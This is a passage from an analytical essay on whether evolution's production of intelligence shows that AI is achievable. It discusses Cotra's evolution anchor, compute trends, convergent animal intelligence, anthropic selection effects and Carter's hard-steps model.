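All these totals also assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough, an assumption that both *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) and *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* question. If one planet in a thousand succeeded, an engineer should expect to need about a thousand times Cotra's total. The multiplier is 10^1000 under Hard Intelligence, and no gain in efficiency would matter. Erdil puts the likely correction at no more than six orders of magnitude, though Ahuja and Schmidt note that his figure depends heavily on one economist's model of how civilizations spread through space.

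### Winfield's energy bill

In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield estimates the energy artificial evolution would need. He multiplies the number of generations, the size of the population, and the energy needed to simulate and test one individual. For the last of these, he starts from a simple robot with a neural network the size of a nematode's. Simulating it takes about 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times what a very small living organism uses.

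He estimates that one human-equivalent individual would require 0.1 exajoules, after scaling up to the number of connections in a human brain and allowing for longer tests. An exajoule is 10^18 joules, and the world used about 539 exajoules in 2010. He then multiplies by a million to cover all the individuals, generations, competing species and failed runs, which gives 100,000 exajoules, or roughly 200 years of the world's energy use.

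Winfield calls the factor of a million very optimistic, and it is. A single population of a thousand, evolving for a thousand generations, would use up that factor, so his energy budget, though very large, allows for very little evolution. If each FLOP requires erasing 100 to 1,000 bits, as Erdil assumes, a computer working at the Landauer limit at room temperature would need about 30,000 to 300,000 exajoules for Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP. Winfield's budget would cover Cotra's total only on a computer close to that limit, and Erdil thinks real systems fall four or five orders of magnitude short of it.

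### What developers have done with far less

In 2020 the most advanced language model, GPT-3, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Epoch AI gives about 2.5 × 10^24 for PaLM, a 2022 Google model, which is about 17 orders of magnitude below Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41. Astral Codex Ten also reports that the computing available for training has grown about 3.6-fold a year. Six years of growth at that rate from GPT-3 would put the largest training runs of 2026 at around 2 × 10^26 FLOP. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but that hardly matters when the remaining gap to the evolution anchor is nearly 15 orders of magnitude.

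Better algorithms narrow the gap somewhat. Astral Codex Ten estimates that they make each FLOP about three times as productive every year. Cotra defined her anchors in 2020 FLOP, meaning the computation needed with 2020 algorithms. In those units, the training runs of 2026 would equal about 10^29 FLOP, which is above her lifetime anchor but about 12 orders of magnitude below her evolution anchor.

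With this fraction of evolution's computing, developers have built systems that do a good deal of skilled work. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Astral Codex Ten, models have moved from tasks of seconds to tasks of hours and were about to reach a day. In May 2026, METR's "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" put an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and noted that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

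People agree much less about how near this is to human-level AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted by language models and checked by people, find that forecasts have moved sharply earlier. Prediction markets and forecasting models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. In the most recent large expert survey they cite, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047, while some leaders of AI companies expect human-level systems within one to four years. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, but people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Tests don't settle the matter, because models often reach the top scores within two years and the questions sometimes appear in their training data.

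Cotra's own median forecast of 2050 now seems too late to many people who follow the field. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error mainly to her assumption that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, when the real figure was nearer 200 per cent. The evolution anchor contributed little to the error, since the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor based on a human brain that plans over hours or days.

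A commenter on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* concludes more harshly that anchoring on evolution's computing "completely fails to postdict the success of deep learning". The anchor has indeed been a poor estimate of what AI requires, since someone who believed that AI would need 10^41 FLOP would have been astonished by the systems of 2026. But the criticism doesn't apply to its use as an upper bound, which is compatible with AI needing any smaller amount.

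### Whether the argument still needs evolution

The argument from problem difficulty needed evidence from outside biology that engineers can do what evolution did, and there is now a fair amount. Engineers have produced many of the abilities in question with perhaps a millionth of a billionth of the computing that repeating evolution would take, and without first evolving simple animals such as worms.

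That ratio makes them look better than it should, though, because natural selection had to find a brain that could learn, whereas a training run starts from a learning method that people have already worked out. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* separates the two jobs. An outer algorithm edits an inner one, which interacts with the world. In human evolution, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain was the inner one, and their counterparts in AI are the training procedure and the trained model.

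A commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* thinks that training an AI model resembles one person's learning more than it resembles evolution. A person of 31 has lived for about 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a common estimate for the brain, that makes 10^24 FLOP. Training PaLM in 2022 took more than that, so by this standard training takes a lot of computation. Researchers still had to find the learning method, using brains that evolution had produced, and none of the totals include their thinking.

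Still, the evolutionary argument is less necessary for judging the prospects of AI than it was in 2012. *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines* points out that the brain was for decades the only intelligent system available for comparison, but that researchers can now measure directly how the skills of AI systems grow with the resources behind them. The same reasoning applies to evolution. It is no longer needed to show that engineers can produce the abilities AI already has. It remains relevant to the abilities AI still lacks, because it shows that some physical system can have them and that a blind search has found such a system at least once.

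### From AI's success back to evolution

One can also reverse the inference and treat success in AI as evidence that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Suppose that the three people in the earlier hypothetical example each began with even odds on whether it was hard, and that engineers then build human-level AI within the fixed period. The moderate had put the chance of AI at 80 per cent if intelligence was not hard to evolve and 10 per cent if it was. Success therefore favours "not hard" by 8 to 1 and raises her confidence in it from 50 to 89 per cent. The pessimist, who had put the chances at 5 and 1 per cent, rises to 83 per cent. The very optimistic person, who had put them at 95 and 90 per cent, rises only to 51 per cent because he expected engineers to succeed either way.

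This is weaker evidence for the moderate and the pessimist than it looks, because they assumed that engineers would have to find intelligence for themselves, and current language models learn from text that evolved minds wrote. Any civilization that builds AI is likely to have such text, even if its own evolution was a one-in-10^1000 fluke. Training on it is a little like brain emulation, because the engineers copy some of what evolution produced. That makes AI more likely to succeed even if intelligence was very hard to evolve. If the moderate raises her probability of success in that case from 10 to 60 per cent, seeing AI succeed moves her only from 50 to 57 per cent.

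Quintin Pope's calculation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* suggests how much such a record might contain. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while genes update once. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn passes into their culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The inputs are guesses, but a model trained on text clearly starts with a great deal that natural selection never had. Pope concludes that evolution is a very bad guide to how AI training will go, and if he is right, AI training is probably a bad guide to evolution too.

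A defender of the backward inference might reply that the text probably doesn't explain everything, since text can't reason and something has to learn from it. Shulman and Bostrom describe Hard Intelligence as a world in which workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path of improvement leads to human-level performance. Developers have found algorithms that work for many purposes, and these have improved fairly steadily with more computing. This is evidence against the idea that such algorithms are almost impossible to find, but it is weaker evidence about natural selection, because a learner with billions of human examples may improve smoothly where one with none would get stuck. Better evidence would come from a system that learned to reason generally in a simulated world without any human examples, though its designers would still have been able to study brains and use their own intelligence.

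Evolution may also have been lucky at a stage that AI research can skip, such as the origin of complex cells. Engineers don't need cells to build AI, so luck of that kind would make civilizations rare without making AI any harder to build.

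## Why our own existence is biased evidence, and what convergent evolution can add

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. Its success on Earth would be excellent evidence for this if we had picked Earth at random from all the planets with life.

Earth is not a randomly chosen planet, and every evolved civilization will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, however rarely that happens. Shulman presents the disagreement over this evidence as a choice between taking Earth as typical of all planets or only of those with a civilization.

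SSA, the rule of reasoning as if you were a random sample from your reference class, makes the objection precise. If the reference class is "evolved intelligent beings", our observation has probability 1 under both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence. The likelihood ratio, the factor by which evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses, is therefore 1.

The objection removes a piece of evidence that intelligence evolves easily, but that isn't evidence that it is hard to evolve. The objection also applies to everything that intelligence depended on. Shulman and Bostrom warn that selection effects might hide how rare nervous systems, complex cells, life itself, the layout of the Solar System or even the laws of physics are.

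Abilities that evolved outside our own line of descent provide a different kind of evidence. Suppose you consider two hypotheses about echolocation, or biological sonar, equally likely. One is that it exists on 1 per cent of planets with populations of observers like ours, and the other is that it exists on all of them. You then learn that bats on Earth echolocate.

- Common echolocation: 1/2 × 1 = 1/2
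- Rare echolocation: 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200

The evidence favours common echolocation by 100 to 1, so your confidence that echolocation is common rises from 50 to about 99 per cent. The condition about similar populations matters because, under SSA, you reason as if you were randomly selected from all observers. If planets with echolocation had far more people than other planets, a random observer would probably live on one even if they were rare.

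### What a second appearance shows

Bats don't provide much evidence about intelligence. Someone using SSA needs an ability that matters to intelligence but that observers could have failed to find outside their own ancestry. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same ability in separate lineages, can provide one. The selection effect guarantees that we will find each necessary step at least once, among our ancestors, but not that we will find any of them in another lineage.

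Suppose that one stage of our evolution led from a simple nervous system to something like a crow's intelligence. Say the chance that another lineage on Earth also gets through this stage is one in two if the stage is easy, and one in a million if it is hard. Observers will find that their own lineage succeeded in either case, but finding a second success favours "easy" by 500,000 to 1.

This is strong evidence about one stage. How far it supports the evolutionary argument depends on which stages we can test by studying the animals around us.

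### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. According to Shulman and Bostrom, it was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, and they remember, communicate visually and use tools.

Later work on cuttlefish, relatives of octopuses, supports the same conclusion. *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and the perception of time, describes experiments in which a cue's meaning depends on the setting. After a delay, the cuttlefish see identical cues and can choose correctly only by recalling where and under what conditions they learned each meaning. The review attributes episodic-like memory, a memory for particular events, to cuttlefish, although they have no hippocampus, the structure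 associated with such memory in vertebrates. If octopuses and cuttlefish are as capable as this suggests, we can reject the hypothesis that evolving a brain capable of complex learning from a worm's nervous system takes extraordinary luck.

Corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays, last shared an ancestor with us about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom cite a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. In the wild, crows make tools from sticks and leaves and use deception to protect their food stores.

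*Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) recounts that primates long dominated the study of animal minds because researchers were looking for the roots of human intelligence. Work on birds has since narrowed the apparent gap between birds and primates. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* reports that crows and parrots often perform about as well as primates, and that some jays plan for the future. *Time in mind* puts the common ancestor of corvids and great apes at about 320 million years ago and finds that the two groups converge in memory, planning and social understanding. *Digitized endocasts and brains*, which compares living and fossil animals, also finds that living birds and mammals have similar brain sizes relative to their bodies, while living reptiles have smaller ones. Corvids are therefore evidence against the view that evolution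 needed extraordinary luck at any step between early land vertebrates and roughly ape-level intelligence.

Elephants are closer relatives, and Shulman and Bostrom date our last common ancestor with them to about 100 million years ago. This is consistent with the estimate in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* that placental mammals, which include elephants and people, split from marsupials 147 to 160 million years ago. Elephants use tools, have a sense of number and can recognize themselves in mirrors, and Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that ranks them with the non-human great apes. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* makes a similar comparison for elephants, whales, dolphins and some birds. Elephants are evidence against extraordinary luck between the early placental mammals and apes. Corvids already provide such evidence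 for a longer period that includes this one, but elephants have mammalian brains, so it is easier to argue that their intelligence is the same sort of thing as ours.

### How much the cases change the overall estimate

Intelligence could have been hard to evolve in several ways, and the probability that it was hard is the sum of the probabilities of each. Ruling out one of them lowers the total. In the hypothetical example below, someone assigns equal probability to Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, divides the probability of Hard Intelligence equally among four stages, and then takes the animals as proof that one of those stages was easy.

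| Where evolution needed extraordinary luck | Before considering the animals | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50% | 57.1% |
| Before the first nervous systems | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| In the first nervous systems | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Between those and animals like crows | 12.5% | 0% |
| Between such animals and humans | 12.5% | 14.3% |

Confidence in Non-hard Intelligence rises by only 7 percentage points, even though the evidence is decisive about the stage it covers. The size of the rise depends heavily on the starting figures. If someone had initially thought that nearly all the difficulty lay in getting from a simple brain to a complex one, their confidence would rise much more.

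Engineers already have computers, so they can also ignore any luck that evolution needed before the first nervous systems. Counting only the three later stages lowers the probability of a difficulty that might matter for AI from 37.5 to about 29 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom point out more generally that convergence is more significant if the innovations relevant to AI mostly came after nervous systems.

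### Doubts about the animals themselves

The zero in the table is too generous. Behaviour that looks like a step towards human intelligence may come from a kind of brain that could never have evolved humanlike intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare such brains to chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that programmers can't easily adapt to other tasks. An octopus's methods might be equally hard to extend. If so, the ease with which they evolved would be weak evidence about how difficult AI is.

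This doubt applies most to octopuses. *The Cosmic Zoo*, which argues that intelligence evolved independently in several groups once nervous systems existed, also warns against comparing unrelated animals by brain size. Two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are outside its brain. In *Cephalopod Brains*, Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues (2018) say it is still an open question how far, if at all, the brains of octopuses and their relatives have an equivalent in vertebrates.

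Animals with brains more like ours raise the opposite problem, because they may owe their intelligence to something we both inherited from a common ancestor. Eyes, for example, developed in many lineages and differ greatly in structure, but they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, such as PAX6, which the common ancestor already had. Even if opsins had been extremely unlikely to evolve, we could still find eyes in many lineages. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor might likewise have been essential to later intelligence and extremely improbable.

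Smaers, Turner and colleagues (2018), in *A cerebellar substrate for cognition evolved multiple times independently in mammals*, found that the lateral cerebellum changed independently in several mammalian lineages. This part of the brain plays a role in higher cognition, so the finding is a possible example of convergence. But those lineages all modified a structure that only mammals have, so the finding doesn't show that the structure itself was easy to evolve.

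There is thus a trade-off between independence and relevance. Octopuses share little with us beyond very old traits, which makes them a good independent test, but we can't be sure that their intelligence resembles ours. Elephants' intelligence probably resembles ours, but they share much more of our evolutionary history. Crows fall in between and are arguably the best single case.

All these animals have neurons. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so convergence can't rule out that they were arbitrarily difficult to evolve. This is a more serious worry for AI than an improbable planet would be, because neurons might do something that programmers have failed to notice. Models of single neurons predict their behaviour impressively well, but they could still leave out something subtle that matters. However, engineers can study and dissect animal nervous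 systems, as Shulman points out, so they don't have to invent the neuron from nothing.

### The extinction 66 million years ago

Crows, elephants and people may also owe their intelligence to the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs other than birds about 66 million years ago. Perhaps the animals that dominated before then had kept brains small, and only a catastrophe severe enough to remove them but mild enough to spare our ancestors could have changed that. In that case, clever birds and mammals would exist for the same reason we do and would not be independent evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve.

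The fossil record of birds gives this some support. In *Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution*, Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues (2020) reconstructed how brain and body size evolved together in more than 2,000 birds and other dinosaurs. They found that dinosaurs and early birds had similar relative brain sizes, and that the major shifts came in the aftermath of the extinction. Crows and parrots then reached the largest brains of any birds by different routes. In this reconstruction, parrots mainly shrank their bodies, while corvids grew in both body and brain, with the brain growing faster.

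Mammals fit this pattern less well. *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022) finds that their relative brain size fell at first because their bodies grew faster than their brains. The Carnegie Museum of Natural History, two of whose researchers worked on the study, says that body size took priority over brain size for the first 10 million years. Several lineages then evolved large brains independently during the Eocene, the epoch that followed. The study attributes this to growing competition as ecosystems filled up. If that is right, the extinction may have created the opportunity, but brains grew because of competition, a more ordinary cause that had the same effect in several lineages.

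Octopuses could provide a cleaner test if they were already intelligent before the extinction. In *Earliest octopuses were giant top predators in Cretaceous oceans*, Ikegami, Mutterlose and colleagues (2026) examined 27 fossil jaws between about 100 and 72 million years old. They found that in the largest jaw of each of two species, the right edge is more worn than the left, and infer that the animals favoured one side when feeding. Other research has linked this habit to highly developed brains, so they conclude that the earliest octopuses already had advanced intelligence.

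Lopsided wear on two jaws is limited evidence of intelligence. Yasuhiro Iba, who worked on the study, concedes in Refractor's *Intelligent 'krakens' really did rule the seas 100 million years ago* that nobody can measure intelligence directly from fossils. The Oxford zoologist Tim Coulson, who took no part in the research, finds the inference plausible but says we can't tell quite how smart the animals were (Guy, 2026, *Giant, 60-foot octopuses were apex predators 100 million years ago*). Older fossils are unlikely to help for now. A specimen more than 300 million years old was once thought to be the earliest octopus, but Buehler (2026) reports in *The 'oldest fossil octopus' is probably another animal* that it may be a half-rotten nautilus.

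So the fossils don't show that any animal was as clever as a crow before the extinction. Still, the objection holds only if octopuses also owe their intelligence to the catastrophe, and the replacement of dinosaurs on land gives no reason to think they do.

The extinction was also a small piece of luck compared with the luck Hard Intelligence implies. Sandberg notes that our ancestors must have survived at least five major mass extinctions. We can't infer the typical rate of useful disasters directly from this record, because a worse catastrophe would have left nobody to find it. But even if only one planet in a million had a suitable catastrophe, that would account for only a tiny part of the 1 in 10^1000 odds.

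It would matter even less to engineers, who don't need dinosaurs to die out before they can build AI. Shulman and Bostrom take a similar view of other favourable background conditions. Earth's geology or its place in the Solar System may have helped every lineage, and we can't detect that from convergent evolution. But such conditions seem unlikely to correspond to serious problems in designing AI. They matter more for the argument from evolutionary algorithms, since someone who reran evolution on a computer would have to supply a favourable environment.

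### Why we have no equals

Nothing outside our own lineage has come close to human-level intelligence. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* contrasts the repeated evolution of ape-like abilities with the single, late appearance of human intelligence. One could infer that the last stage is the hard one, because if our level had been within easy reach of crows and elephants, one of them would surely have reached it.

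Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to become technological may prevent others from following. Humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions, including, on their account, the extinction of all other hominids. If another species had become technological before us, it would probably have done the same to our ancestors. A technological species would therefore usually have no equals even if the last stage were easy, so our lack of equals is weak evidence that it was hard.

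This reply defends the evolutionary argument but doesn't add support for it, because our being alone isn't evidence that the last stage was easy either. Estimating how hard that stage was requires a correction like the one used to estimate the frequency of disasters that would have wiped us out. We can't find such a disaster in our own past, however common they are, just as we can't find an earlier species that would have stopped us from evolving.

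Pre-emption also depends on technology. An intelligent species that could not manipulate the world well enough to build anything might not stop others from evolving intelligence. Most of the clever animals discussed here can use tools, but Shulman and Bostrom mention whales and dolphins as possible exceptions. If human-level intelligence were very easy to reach from a dolphin's abilities, dolphins could have reached it long ago without preventing us from evolving. Their failure to do so is evidence against the most optimistic view of the last stage, but weak evidence, because intelligence may be less useful to an animal that can't make things.

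### Counting future AIs as observers

So far the reference class has contained only evolved beings. If it also includes future AIs, SSA can count against the conclusion of the evolutionary argument. In God's Coin Toss, a low room number favoured heads because tails would have put people in hundreds of higher rooms. Being human could favour hard AI in the same way. Suppose that 10^11 humans ever live, and that 10^17 conscious AIs come after them if AI is easy, but none if AI is hard. A random member of the class is certain to be human if AI is hard, but has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being human if AI is easy. Someone who started with even odds and then took into account that they were human would end up at about a million to one against easy AI, and no evidence from crows or octopuses could outweigh that.

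Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, defends an argument of this kind. He uses the widest possible reference class, all conscious observers in all of space and time. Animals are a problem for this class because they vastly outnumber us, so a random observer should expect to be one. Pereira responds by weighting each mind by its amount of conscious experience, assuming that a human has much more than a mouse. He admits that it is an open question whether the difference is large enough to offset animals' greater numbers.

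His argument concerns AI that surpasses the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. He reasons that if we create one such system, many will follow, and they will have most of the conscious experience that ever exists. Human experience would then be highly atypical. Since we should expect ours to be fairly typical, he concludes that we will probably not create such AI.

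The effect on human-level AI is weaker. Ruling out some futures in which AI goes far beyond us also rules out some in which it passes our level, so human-level AI becomes less likely, but Pereira allows that its probability could still be over 50 per cent. He does not identify a particular obstacle. Superintelligent AI might be harder to build than people imagine, or we might destroy ourselves first, in which case AI could still be technically easy.

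The same principle also supports the premise about evolution. If human-level intelligence were very rare on planets with animals, nearly all conscious experience would belong to animals, and a random sample of it would almost never be human. Pereira therefore expects human-level intelligence to evolve fairly often. With his reference class, our existence no longer has a likelihood ratio of 1. It is evidence for Non-hard Intelligence, which the evolutionary argument needs, but also evidence against an abundance of the machines that the argument leads us to expect.

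One way to avoid this problem is to deny that the machines would be conscious. *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* reaches that conclusion by similar reasoning. The conclusion would not affect the case for easy AI, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. The essay also considers an objection to all such reasoning. Prehistoric people who applied it would have concluded that modern civilization, with its far larger population, was unlikely ever to exist.

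In another reply, *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* accepts that you can treat yourself as typical of everyone who has lived so far, but rejects including people who don't exist yet, because that would require knowledge of events that haven't happened. Pereira answers with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. Three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand receive them in a later one. If you have an emerald but don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, since five thousand people would win that bet and only three would lose. But the example gives Pereira less support than he needs, because everyone in it knows that the later group will exist, whereas he is trying to find out whether there will be any conscious AIs.

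SSA can't settle the dispute because it doesn't specify which reference class to use. Shulman and Bostrom use classes such as "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings", which leave out AIs. With these classes, the fact that we are not AIs carries no information, so Pereira's conclusion doesn't follow.

This freedom makes it harder to use convergent evolution as evidence. If you shrink the class further, to include only people who have made exactly your observations, everyone in it has seen clever crows. In a cosmos large enough to contain such people whether or not clever crows are a fluke, the crows stop being evidence, just as the room number did when the class contained only people in the first ten rooms. An SSA user therefore needs a class wide enough to include people on planets without clever crows, but narrow enough to exclude future AIs. "Evolved intelligent beings" meets both conditions,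 but SSA provides no basis for choosing it over Pereira's class.

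## What the timing of evolution on Earth shows

The dates of evolutionary events are evidence about our whole evolutionary history, while clever animals are evidence about only the part from the first nervous systems to something like an ape. The physicist Brandon Carter drew a pessimistic conclusion from these dates in 1983, but the same reasoning also limits how many times evolution can have depended on extraordinary luck.

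### Carter's coincidence

Intelligent life took more than 4 billion years to appear on Earth. The slowly brightening Sun will probably make the planet too hot for complex life in roughly another billion years. The time intelligence took to appear is therefore similar to the total time Earth stays habitable. Carter found this similarity odd, because the pace of evolution depends on mutation and selection, whereas the habitable period depends on how quickly a star burns its fuel.

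Carter's explanation starts from the time evolution would typically need to produce intelligent observers on a planet like ours. Nobody can calculate this time from biology, so it might be much shorter than the habitable period, about the same, or much longer. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared long ago, so Carter rejected that possibility. It would be a coincidence if the two were about the same. If the typical time is much longer, most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. On the few where it evolves in time, its evolution will usually have taken up a good part of the habitable period, as it did on Earth.

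The conclusion depends on starting with a broad range of possibilities. For example, you might think intelligence typically takes anywhere from a million to 10^16 years to evolve, with each factor of ten equally likely. You treat its evolution as a single event with a constant chance per year, and you follow SSA with the reference class "evolved intelligent beings", so you consider only planets where it happened in time. You then start with a 60 per cent probability that the typical time is over 10 billion years. This rises to about 92 per cent once you take into account that intelligence took 4.4 billion of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years to evolve. Nearly all the remaining probability lies between 1 and 10 billion years.

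If your range had stopped at 10^12 years, the probability would have risen from 33 to about 79 per cent. In both cases the dates are strong evidence against short times, but they fit 10^11 years and 10^15 years almost equally well. The final probability of very long times therefore depends almost entirely on the probability you gave them at the start.

This weakens the evolutionary argument. Shulman and Bostrom accept that Carter's reasoning counts against very easy evolution, but they find its implications about the number of difficult steps more encouraging.

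### Five locks and one hour

Carter thought the difficulty lay in a few essential transitions. A hard step is a transition whose expected waiting time, once its prerequisites are in place, is longer than the planet stays habitable. The selection effect largely prevents us from identifying the hardest steps by how long they took.

*Must Early Life Be Easy?*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), illustrates the problem with a lock-picker who has one hour to open five locks. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial. The lock-picker tries combinations at random and doesn't remember which have failed. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Nearly every attempt to open all five within the hour fails, and we hear only about the attempts that succeed.

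In the successful runs, the two easy locks take roughly their usual times. The third takes 0.20 hours on average, and the fourth and fifth take 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times as hard as the other. The average time left at the end is also 0.24 hours. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take between 0.2 and 0.3 hours on average in successful runs.

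A lock that takes ten hours to open on average has a small chance of opening in any given minute, and that chance stays the same throughout. If it does open within the hour, it is therefore about as likely to have opened in the fifth minute as in the fiftieth. The same is true of the million-year lock, whose chance per minute is far smaller but just as constant. The difficulty of a hard lock determines how rarely people open it in time, but has almost no effect on when in the hour they do.

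### Counting the hard steps

The same idea gives a simple formula. Suppose that intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order, and that each has a constant chance per year once the previous one has occurred. Call these chances λ₁, λ₂ and so on up to λₙ. Because they are all very small, the chance that evolution has completed every step by time *t* is approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

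Now let *T* be the length of the habitable period. Only planets that succeed within *T* have observers, so we divide by the same expression with *T* in place of *t*. The λs and the n! cancel, and the share of successful planets that finish by time *t* is

(t / T)ⁿ

Since the λs have gone, the formula works equally well for steps that typically take 50 billion years and steps that typically take 10^50.

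One can also picture the hard steps as *n* points that fall at random in the habitable period. They divide it into *n* + 1 pieces, each with an average length of T / (n + 1), and the last piece is the time left after intelligence appears. Earth's oceans may have formed as early as 4.4 billion years ago, and about 1.1 billion habitable years may remain, which would make *t* 4.4 billion years and *T* 5.5 billion.

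| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish within 4.4 billion years | Average time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.75 billion years |
| 3 | 51% | 1.4 billion years |
| 7 | 21% | 0.7 billion years |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.26 billion years |

Hanson calculated the figure for seven steps. With a hundred steps, only about two successful planets in 10 billion would finish as early as Earth did.

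In this model, our actual date is most probable if there were four or five hard steps, which fits the range in the literature. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) cite one estimate of four, a later one by Carter of five or six, and a third study in which as many as twelve are compatible with the evidence. Carter originally allowed only one or two, because he expected Earth to stay habitable for about another 5 billion years.

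His revision shows how much the estimated number of hard steps depends on the time remaining, which is uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom treat a billion years as an upper limit and concede that, if we had not evolved, some natural event might have ended the prospects of large mammals much sooner. If only 100 million years remained, that would match the average time left over after 44 hard steps.

Hanson's result also weakens the common inference that life starts easily because it appeared early in Earth's history, perhaps within 400 million years of the oceans forming. If the origin of life is the first of five hard steps in a window of 5.2 billion years, it would happen that early on about a third of the planets that complete all five, even if it were extremely improbable.

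The limit on the number of steps, however, favors the evolutionary argument. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects can't have concealed hundreds or thousands of hard steps. If human intelligence had needed a thousand separate, very lucky innovations in brain design, successful planets would have had an average of only 5.5 million years to spare. Between the few hard steps that may have occurred, ordinary evolution must have been enough to produce the progress we see in the fossil record.

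Hard Intelligence is still possible, but only in a narrower form. If the odds of intelligence evolving were 1 in 10^1000, that improbability can't have been spread over thousands of hard steps. If there were ten hard steps, each would need odds of roughly 1 in 10^100.

### The last six million years

Shulman and Bostrom apply the model to the period since the human and chimpanzee lines split, and are highly confident that it contained at most one hard step. A simple calculation seems to support the stronger claim that it probably contained none. The period lasted about six million years, which is about 0.14 per cent of 4.4 billion years. If five hard steps fell at random, the chance that any of them landed in a particular stretch of that length would be about 0.7 per cent.

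The model doesn't support that stronger claim, because the last six million years end with the arrival of observers and so aren't a randomly chosen period. Observers arrive once evolution has completed the final hard step and any easy steps that follow it. If those easy steps took less than six million years, the final hard step must fall in this period, however improbable it was. If they took 500 million years, the final hard step must have come much earlier. We can't tell which is the case from the number of hard steps and the date of our arrival.

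Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, report that Carter's two original candidates for hard steps were the genetic code and a "final breakthrough in cerebral development", which presumably came after the split from chimpanzees. They also surveyed later writers' lists of hard steps, all of which include the origin of our species.

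The model does make a second hard step in the same period improbable. Suppose there were five hard steps in all, the last has only just happened, and the other four occurred at random times in the preceding 4.4 billion years. The table gives the chance that at least one of those four happened after our lineage split from each animal's.

| Animal | Time since the last common ancestor | Chance of another hard step since then |
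|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 6 million years | 0.5% |
| Elephants | 100 million years | 9% |
| Crows | 300 million years | 25% |
| Octopuses | 560 million years | 42% |

Timing alone is therefore strong evidence only about the recent past. Convergent evolution is better evidence about the long period between worms and apes. Together, they leave a single step between apes and people as the one obvious place for extraordinary luck after the first nervous systems. Shulman also allows that human intelligence may be a hard step from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus.

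Language is one candidate for such a step. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe a theory that human language depends on an operation called merge, which combines two items into a set and so lets people build phrases inside other phrases. If merge required several genetic changes that were useless separately, natural selection could not have favoured them one at a time, and the combination might have been extremely improbable. Other researchers think that language evolved gradually under selection, as eyes did. Language models may avoid this obstacle because they learn from human text.

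The figure of 0.5 per cent also assumes that evolution never loses a hard step. But a catastrophe could kill every animal with some innovation, and evolution would then have to produce it again. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) adds such setbacks to Carter's model. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall find that if catastrophes affect complex life more than simple life, the gaps between hard steps shrink towards the present. This is because a disaster has little time to undo the first of two late steps if the second soon follows.

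If such a catastrophe struck every 100 million years on average, the chance of a second hard step in the last six million years would rise from 0.5 per cent to about 6 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom expect plausible rates of disaster to have a limited effect on the total number of steps, because a longer gap also gives the next step more time to occur. The correction matters more for longer periods. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that the increase in biological complexity over the last 500 million years may include hard steps that researchers have overlooked, and much of the evolution of brains happened in that time.

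### How rare the dates make intelligence

Carter argued informally from a broad range of possible waiting times. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned his argument into a calculation, which makes it possible to see how broad the range has to be.

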